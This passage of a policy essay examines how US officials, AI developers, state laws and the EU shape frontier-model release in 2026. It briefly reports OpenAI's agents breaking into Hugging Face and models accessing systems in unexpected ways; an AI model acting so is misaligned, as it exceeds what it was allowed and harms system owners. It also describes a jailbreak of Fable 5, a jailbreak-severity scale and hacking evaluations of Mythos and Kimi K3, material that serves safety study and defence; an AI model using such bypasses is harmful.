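In July the White House appeared to take over the choice of partners more generally. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Mythos scheme (Project Glasswing) and OpenAI's equivalent (Daybreak) now required government approval. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves.

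The new arrangement runs through a government programme called Gold Eagle. Quartz (2026), again citing CNBC, reports that the programme would create a central body whose approval developers would need before bringing any partner into a launch. The White House calls participation voluntary. CNBC relied on people familiar with the matter, so these details are less certain than those of the GPT-5.6 launch, where the developer confirmed the request.

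If the reports are right, the US government has moved from reviewing a model to deciding who may compete with it. Foreign companies have particular reason to worry, because the officials who draw up the list answer to American voters and pursue American law enforcement and intelligence goals. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether even friendly governments could get on the list.

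### A finished framework that nobody has published

The White House declared the voluntary framework complete at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, while allied governments were still waiting to see the rules, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials showed it to more than ten American companies in a closed meeting. The officials had no plans to publish it, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

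Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who attended. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the government's 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, so the review would examine roughly what customers will get.

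The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It also does little about Chinese developers, since it works only with companies that want good relations with the US government. "China doesn't care about that," a source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Washington therefore controls access only to American hosted models, which are the most capable but no longer the only useful ones.

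No single official was in charge by August. According to one report, the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary led the work jointly, and some who attended the meeting were unsure whether the text was final. Jurisdiction inside the government also matters abroad, because a Brazilian or German diplomat who wants access for a national hospital system has to know whom to ask.

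The framework remained secret into November. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the text published. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that one unknown was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

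Secrecy limits how the American arrangement can spread, because only a small circle knows the NSA's threshold and nobody else can copy it. The EU's AI Act is public, so other countries can copy it, and a company in Seoul can follow the Code of Practice without dealing with the AI Office. Foreign users receive models that have been through the American review, but their governments do not learn what the review measures or how well a model did.

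### The September accord and its December deadlines

A separate arrangement looks more like an ordinary standard. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord on how the companies control their own AI. The companies promised to introduce strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and have a board committee review the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open turning these steps into law later.

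The accord initially had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company is to have an internal team to monitor model safety and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Those controls should, among other things, ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Unexpected access of this kind led the European Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

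The accord could affect foreign users more deeply than the preview does. If an auditor finds that a company monitors its AI agents badly, the fault affects every country where the company sells them, and the company can hardly fix it for Americans alone. But the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By early December the companies had agreed to hire auditors but had not yet presented an audit.

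### Whether developers can refuse

Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together give the president the powers of a licensing authority: deciding what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Conner makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but rejects the view that, if the steps are voluntary, developers are setting the standard and the government is only asking.

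The argument depends on the government's ability to threaten developers. On 12 June, ten days after the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited launch that it did not want. Conner argues that OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that displeased the administration, and that every developer since has had to assume it could be treated the same way.

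Other specialists reach similar conclusions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Yicai that the White House runs a "soft compliance" system, in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials see a national security risk in its model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the June directive a "standardless export letter" in an essay for Lawfare. (Conner's October article also appeared in Lawfare, so the two pieces by Conner count as one voice.)

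The order of events complicates Conner's account. According to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of the same treatment therefore cannot explain why those talks began. It may still explain how they ended, since holding back its main product is a much greater sacrifice for a company than briefing officials on a model.

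The directive does not legally contradict the order, despite Conner's suggestion, because the disclaimer never applied to export controls. But this makes the developers' position worse. Applicants for an ordinary licence can read the criteria, receive a decision and challenge it in court. An informal request comes with none of these protections, because officially there is no decision to challenge.

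A dispute in December shows that developers keep some freedom. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography after their models found weaknesses in it. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, though it said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. They may have found it easier to resist because the government saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in the discoveries. A release against the administration's wishes that brought no penalty would be stronger evidence, but there has been no clear case of one in 2026.

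The order is therefore voluntary, but that word is misleading about the choices a developer has when officials consider a model dangerous. Conner, who wants Congress to set public rules and let courts review restrictions, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The legal label makes very little difference to the freight company in São Paulo, which waited for GPT-5.6 just as long as it would have under a formal licence.

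### Chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) set out a political science theory of this kind of power before frontier models existed. It notes that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. Banks arrange international transfers through shared messaging systems, and much of the internet's traffic passes through a small number of companies. A government with authority over a hub can use it against countries that depend on the network.

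A government can use a hub as a weapon in two ways. It can collect information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can also cut an opponent off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require legal authority over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. A country may host the hub and still be unable to use it as a weapon if its laws do not let officials order a company to disconnect a foreigner.

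Farrell and Newman test this on two networks. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could gather information and exclude a country, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could gather information without anyone's consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to require companies to cut off other states. Since the American economy was the same size in both cases, market size cannot explain the difference.

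Hosted AI models now look more like a network with both effects. CAISI's tests and the 30-day preview give the government early information about what models can do, whereas the original theory concerned information about the people who use the network. The Commerce Department's export powers supply what the chokepoint effect lacked for the internet in 2019. The June directive showed that officials could use these powers to stop foreigners from reaching a model, and unlike financial sanctions, the powers didn't require Europe's agreement.

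A hub gives a government leverage over its users only while they lack a good substitute. Farrell and Newman disagreed with scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected lopsided networks to even out as other hubs developed. Chinese open-weight models could become such a hub. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned after the GPT-5.6 launch that the new policy might help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

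### Comparison with the Brussels Effect

Both the EU and the United States can affect what a user in Brazil receives, but they do so by different means.

| | Brussels Effect | Control by the home government |
|---|---|---|
| Source of leverage | Revenue the developer would lose by leaving the EU | Legal authority over the developer |
| Role of published law | Central, since companies adapt to rules they can read | Small, since the benchmark and framework are secret |
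| What the authority controls | The conditions for offering a model in the EU | Whether, when and to whom the developer releases a model anywhere |
| Speed | Years: a proposal in 2021, enforcement from August 2026 | Days: OpenAI changed the GPT-5.6 launch when officials asked |
| Reversibility | Slow, because new duties or exemptions need an amending law | Fast: general release followed 13 days after the limited one |
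| What a foreign state can do | Copy the law, lobby in Brussels or rely on the EU's version | Ask Washington for access, bargain with the developer or use other models |

Bradford's five conditions apply differently when the developer's home government sets the standard. Market size stops mattering, because a developer cannot escape an American order by giving up American customers. Regulatory capacity still matters, but it consists more of secret expertise and the power to act quickly than of well-written rules. Strict legislation is unnecessary if officials can restrict a single model by letter. Inelasticity now concerns the developer, which would struggle to move its researchers and data centres abroad.

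The role of divisibility, meaning a developer's ability to treat countries differently, changes the most, because an American restriction works with or without it. If the developer can separate customers by country, officials can keep a model from some of them, and otherwise the restriction applies to everyone.

The American government can also stop or delay a model's release everywhere, and the EU cannot force the developer to release it. But American approval does not exempt the developer from European law. The EU can still demand better safeguards in a model that the developer wants to sell there, so a model reaches a German customer only if neither authority blocks it.

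### The Washington Effect that researchers did not expect

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung asked whether American rules might spread as European ones do. They thought this "Washington Effect" was unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter legislation than the EU. They have been right about legislation so far. Trump came to office promising deregulation, and the main federal measures of 2026 have been an executive order, a set of agreements and a voluntary accord. The House of Representatives has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, but the administration acted without waiting for it.

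Their decision tree leaves out the executive's power over supply, because it has no first step in which the company's own government decides whether there will be anything to sell. American officials did not need a new law to add that step, because Congress had given them control of exports long before anyone applied that power to chatbots.

This omission was reasonable for the products they had in mind, since intelligence agencies have little reason to hold back hiring software or medical scanners. They gained a reason when general-purpose models became able to hack, and the White House changed course within months of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought the US might have influence in other ways, with NIST's technical standards spreading worldwide and California's AI rules shaping federal ones. OpenAI now proposes the latter, which it calls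 "reverse federalism", and wants Congress to adopt what California, New York and Illinois have already passed.

In their sense, a Washington Effect would still require American rules to change how companies build or operate their products abroad. The GPT-5.6 episode does not meet that test, because it changed the release date and who the first customers were, but no one has shown that it changed the model itself. The September accord might meet it if the auditors find faults and the companies correct them. But the accord leaves each company to write its own minimum standards, so the government has set the deadline and left most of the content to the developers.

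## The case that developers set the standard and governments write it into law

Under the September accord, officials set the deadlines and the companies supply most of the content. Supporters of the third view think rules for frontier AI usually develop this way. A developer invents a practice to address a problem in its own models and applies it to every customer. Lawmakers later adopt the practice because it already exists and the companies have shown they can operate under it.

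Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, shows how a company's own choice can affect users in other countries. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic made this "safety margin" larger than in any earlier launch, and no American or Brazilian law set its size. If the freight company in São Paulo asks Fable to look for security holes in its customs software, the classifiers may block the request and pass it to a weaker model.

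### From GPT-2 to safety frameworks

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released the others in stages until November and gave a few research groups early access to study misuse. Because GPT-2 was an open-weight model, OpenAI could not take back a version after publishing it. Staged release is much more useful with hosted access, because the developer can expand, restrict or end access at any stage.

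Safety frameworks followed four years later. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic piloted the first one that September. In most frameworks, the developer's commitments apply once a model reaches a set threshold. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

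METR compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found nine elements that recur.

| Element | What the developer says it will do | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Define the abilities that call for new protections | 9 |
| Weight security | Protect the model's files from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Limit access to dangerous abilities | 12 |
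| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold a model back if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | Say when and how often it will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | Revise the policy over time | 12 |

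All twelve companies promise safeguards, oversight and updates, but these promises commit them to little unless they specify the safeguards and who provides the oversight. Promises that could make a company lose a product are less common. The companies also cover different dangers. Meta's policy covers hacking and chemical and biological weapons, while Cohere's focuses more on malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination.

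A company wrote the first framework, but governments helped the practice spread by giving its competitors a reason to write their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. METR compared three policies that August and twelve by December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member of the industry body now has a framework that treats advanced hacking as a key risk, and says the frameworks' core components are in line with the Seoul commitments.

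### Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access

In April 2026 Anthropic set its own release rule for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find unknown flaws in software, write working attacks on them without human guidance and chain several flaws into a new attack. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, puts the cost of some of these runs below $50.

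The law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* cites UK AISI's tests of Mythos in reply to sceptics who might dismiss Anthropic's warnings as publicity. Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model.

Anthropic decided not to offer Mythos to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing to give the people who defend important software a head start on attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all of them American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software.

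The group had about 50 members that spring, when the White House opposed a plan to add 70 more. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 new members, bringing the total to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. The company said it had worked closely with the US government before the expansion and that new members must first meet its security requirements, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

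Many of the new partners maintain code that other organisations rely on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favours large suppliers, and the freight company in São Paulo would not meet it. The company still benefits if a partner fixes software that the company uses. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of fourteen countries "friendly to the U.S." with organisations in the expanded group. The list includes Germany, India and Japan but not Brazil.

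OpenAI planned to select users by the work they do, whereas Glasswing selects organisations by how many people depend on their software. Under OpenAI's planned programme, which had several tiers, customers who work in cyber defence could qualify for "enhanced capabilities" of its latest models, SC Media reported. A small security firm in São Paulo would have a better chance under OpenAI's rule, at least in principle.

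American law left these choices to the companies. CMS points out that California's SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. The law also caps fines at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer.

The US government then borrowed the design. Executive Order 14409 came less than two months after Glasswing began, and Anthropic says it worked with officials as they developed the government's approach. The order kept the tier of trusted partners but put the government ahead of them for access and gave officials a part in choosing them.

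### Three state laws

Company practice has passed into law most clearly in the American states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six state bills with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Four measures appear in all nine: the developer writes a safety framework, publishes it (often with parts blacked out), assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Companies began doing all four voluntarily in 2023.

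Three of the six state bills are now law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Write and publish | Write and publish | Write and publish |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
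| Outside audit | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it had one | Same as California | Required every year from 2028 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident threatens someone's life. The New York and California laws apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's act sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

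SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, although the developer still writes the promise. As with the EU's rules, an assessment done for California also covers the model the developer sells in Brazil.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, went well beyond what companies were doing. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on the operators of large computing clusters. Companies fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Legislators also included outside audits in drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, then removed them when industry objected. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

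This is probably the best evidence for the view that developers set the standard. Lawmakers may be learning from good practice or, less flatteringly, companies may have enough political power to remove whatever they dislike. It is hard to tell which from the final text of a law, because either way it would look like what companies already do.

Illinois is an exception, because its legislators required independent checks when these were rare and most companies had not promised them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve company frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. Two months after the governor signed the law, the companies in the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors.

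### Influence in both directions

CSIS doubts that any one party wrote the standard. It plays down the Brussels Effect and says that company policies, state bills and the EU's Code "evolved together" between 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped lead another and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The same few companies commented on every draft. People from poorer countries were largely absent, so Brazil is set to receive a standard it had little part in writing.

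CSIS also gives the American government some of the credit, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 supplied the computing threshold that most state bills still use. But Anthropic's first framework came a month before the order, and testing models against thresholds for dangerous abilities did not begin with the order.

Companies have since begun to rewrite their documents to fit the law. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the EU's Code and secondarily on existing company policies and SB 53. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework maps the company's approach to the Code and to California's law, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The framework defines a systemic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, the same figures as in the state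 laws.

The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The EU's Code covers large-scale manipulation, but the American state laws do not. The EU therefore seems to have led OpenAI to add the topic, although the addition does not prove that OpenAI tests its models differently. The view that developers set the standard fits the years up to 2024 better than the years since, when law and company policy have shaped each other.

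### OpenAI's route from the states to the world

OpenAI wants to extend this process through "reverse federalism", which Lehane (2026) describes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. States would pass laws that mirror one another until together they amounted to a national standard in practice. Congress would then write that standard into federal law, and the United States would use the law as the basis for a global framework.

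Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says every state should require a public safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He credits California with creating the disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with adding the audits.

The argument for the national step is fairly strong. A large developer sells in every state and will rarely write a separate framework for each, so a few similar state laws can govern it nationwide. New York allows 72 hours to report an incident while California usually allows 15 days, but a company can comply with both laws by meeting the shorter deadline.

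Lehane also asks states to avoid "mission creep" and leave national security to federal experts. A standard limited to the elements states already agree on will tend to be low, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in keeping it low. OpenAI wants democratic governments to make the critical decisions, yet the companies were already familiar with two of the three elements before any state required them.

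The global step is much less certain. Lehane cites a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an American-led forum that would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules". The heads of leading developers had discussed the need for a common framework at a G7 meeting that Brazil also attended. The standard would spread because countries want access to the models, whether or not their lawmakers found it convincing. Brazil could join and accept rules that came largely from American companies and states, or stay out and risk losing access to the models. The plan also depends on Washington keeping access open to members, and no government has yet bound itself to do that.

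### A common scale for jailbreaks

Developers are still creating standards, including one for jailbreaks. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with the directive that took the model offline. Anthropic complained that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. On 30 June it announced that it was drafting a standard for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

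The draft asks four questions about a jailbreak:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the technique?

Scorers add up the answers to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers can raise the level if the sum understates the danger, but they cannot lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at 0 whatever the other answers are.

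Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

The choice of comparison matters in practice. Anthropic says several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers got from Fable. Amazon's finding would probably rank at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale. American officials had considered it serious enough to restrict Fable, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called its exact severity contested. A shared scale would have given Anthropic and the officials the same questions to argue about. It would not have settled who does the scoring,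 and a developer scoring jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low.

The scale has advanced since June but remains a proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to those of Anthropic, which belongs to the Forum along with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira compares the system to CVSS, the scale that security teams around the world use to rate ordinary software flaws. No government is known to have agreed to base its decisions on a jailbreak score.

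### Promises that companies can weaken

Companies can later weaken the standards they write for themselves. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute criticises version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework for a "walk-back" on the company's commitment to pause. It says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approach a danger line. Some of the four now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. METR's count of eight companies with conditions for halting development included Anthropic's older version 2.2, so it may overstate how firm those promises are today.

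The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and is not a neutral judge, but a panel of seven outside experts awarded the grades. They gave Anthropic the highest, a C+. Their complaint matches a December 2025 warning in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could lead them to lower their standards together. If one company may relax a safeguard because a competitor has done so, the competitor can then cite that change to justify weakening its own next policy.

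State law does little to stop developers from dropping a pledge to pause, because legislators copied only part of what the companies had promised. They required developers to publish a framework and assess risks, but not to pause. A developer that deletes its pledge can still comply with SB 53, since it has to follow only the framework it currently publishes. The EU's Code is stricter because a developer that signs it may put a model on the European market only after judging the risk acceptable, although the developer makes that judgement first.

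Legal deadlines have improved disclosure. The institute found that five American developers published more detailed frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. However, the pledges to pause in those frameworks became weaker.

Peer pressure has also not worked on every developer. The institute found no full published framework at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, or at Mistral, which it ranked last. Mistral has signed the EU's Code, but neither European rules nor the example of American companies had led it to publish a full framework by June 2026.

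### Releases that a government can overrule

A developer's release decision stands only as long as its home government allows. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with what it called its strongest safeguards ever, but the Commerce Department's directive overrode the launch three days later. CNAS notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

The developer still did much of the work that ended the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, CAISI tested it, and the model returned to users worldwide. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming, so customers in São Paulo are now subject to a safeguard that an American company built to satisfy American officials.

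The government kept more control over Mythos 5, the version of the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June it approved renewed access for a set of American organisations. When Fable returned to the public on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over access for the rest of its Glasswing partners, including the foreign organisations it had chosen itself.

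## The case that restricting access drives countries to other models

A foreign organisation that cannot get Mythos can wait for Anthropic and the US government to finish negotiating or look for another model. Sceptics of American control expect many to look elsewhere, and think that each restriction gives users a reason to leave. Woodward and Rogoyski write, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." The sceptics also think that control of access sets a standard only while users have no alternative.

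### From dependence to lost leverage

The argument starts with companies' dependence on American models. The freight company in São Paulo has built its customs software around one, and losing that model has to hurt. In June, some companies lost access and had to stop work halfway through a task.

A shock such as the June suspension changes a company's plans only if the company expects another one. Woodward and Rogoyski answer the objection that June was an aberration by arguing that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that they have it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames unpredictability more than restriction. Users can plan around a scheduled 30-day review but not an unannounced 18-day shutdown. If Rasser is right, Washington could review every model and still keep most of its foreign customers, provided it published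 the rules.

After the shock, users look for a substitute that does the job at an acceptable price, including the cost of switching. The think tank ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models do not have to match the best American ones, because most business tasks need only a "sufficient" model and Chinese developers already offer several. Users then choose on price, and DeepSeek launched its V4 models in April 2026 at about one-seventh of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

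Finally, the home government loses leverage, because a threat to cut users off matters little to those who can switch to another model. This step requires that American officials have no control over the substitute either, and that its developer follow different safety practices. If Moonshot used the same safeguards as Anthropic, Brazilian companies that switched to it would still get much the same safety standard.

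A company can also weaken the threat of suspension without leaving the American model. Suppose each day without a model costs the freight company $10,000, and it sees a 20 per cent chance each year of another 18-day suspension. Its expected loss is 20 per cent of $180,000, or $36,000 a year. If switching to a weaker model would cause $60,000 a year in mistakes, the company should stay with the American one. But if it could keep a backup model ready for $15,000 a year and cut the interruption to one day, its expected loss would fall to $2,000. Its expected total cost would then be $17,000 a year, less than the $36,000 it would expect to lose without the backup. The company would still send all its work to the American model, so usage statistics would show no change, even though a suspension would now do it little harm.

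### The shift to Chinese models on OpenRouter

The most cited evidence of a move to other models comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to ORF Middle East, Chinese models handled under 2 per cent of the platform's weekly tokens in October 2024 and over 45 per cent in April 2026. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) puts their August share above 60 per cent.

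In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine handled 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens (53 per cent), according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). This figure excludes Chinese models lower in the ranking, so it is not evidence that the Chinese share has fallen since August. Among open-weight models alone, seven Chinese developers had 83 per cent of tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026).

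The timing makes it hard to credit American restrictions with this shift. Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had led for 30 weeks in a row, so their lead began in the week ending 3 May. The Commerce Department did not act against Anthropic until 12 June. The White House had opposed wider access to Mythos in April, but Mythos was never on general sale, so few OpenRouter customers can have switched because they lost it.

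Price is a better explanation. The average price of a million tokens on the platform fell from $0.88 in early January to $0.14 at the end of November, and 凤凰网科技 reports OpenRouter's estimate that 28 per cent of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper open-weight models. American companies have switched too, although they have the least to fear from limits on foreign access. Woodward and Rogoyski mention a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their live workloads on open-weight models.

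Token counts also exaggerate some kinds of use. AI agents reread their instructions and earlier work repeatedly during a task. In October the average agent request on OpenRouter carried about 86,200 tokens, compared with 3,500 for a request from a person, so one agent request counts as much in the rankings as about 25 human ones. Agents sent 79 per cent of the tokens in November but made up only 54 per cent of spending. A cheap model that does bulk work for agents can therefore top the ranking while bringing in little revenue.

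OpenRouter's data leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes the Chinese share look larger than it is, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines, which makes it look smaller. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) also reports that the platform's weekly usage grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. With that much growth, an American developer could lose much of its share and still have far more business than a year earlier.

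A company that uses Kimi through OpenRouter still depends on a hosted service, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a government can close a distribution channel as easily as it can close a developer's own service.

### How good the substitutes are

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, one of the strongest substitutes, in July 2026. Their joint assessment covers only hacking. In one test, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, the model tries to turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. It earns partial credit for crashing the faulty code, then more for reading and changing the program's memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

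UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

On the 32-step simulated attack, K3 got well past GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average, but stayed far behind the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which matters more than its average because it shows that a model anyone can download can complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network once it has a way in. The simulation is easier than a real attack because nobody defends the network and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

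The testers called the results preliminary. K3's weights were not yet public, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the testers to a few tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for the other models.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the simulated network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has more of them. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

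By October, the gap in general ability looked smaller. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives the model 65.7 per cent on a coding test, against 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot itself ranks the model behind the best closed models at hacking.

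American restrictions therefore apply to the models with the weakest substitutes. Executive Order 14409 selects models by their ability to hack, which open-weight developers have found hardest to match. A Brazilian bank that wants to find the flaws in its systems before criminals do has no good replacement for Mythos, but the freight company can use Kimi for its customs declarations. Washington risks much more switching to other models when it suspends a general product such as Fable than when it limits a specialised one.

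Open-weight models are still somewhat useful to defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the attack, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### National plans for sovereign AI

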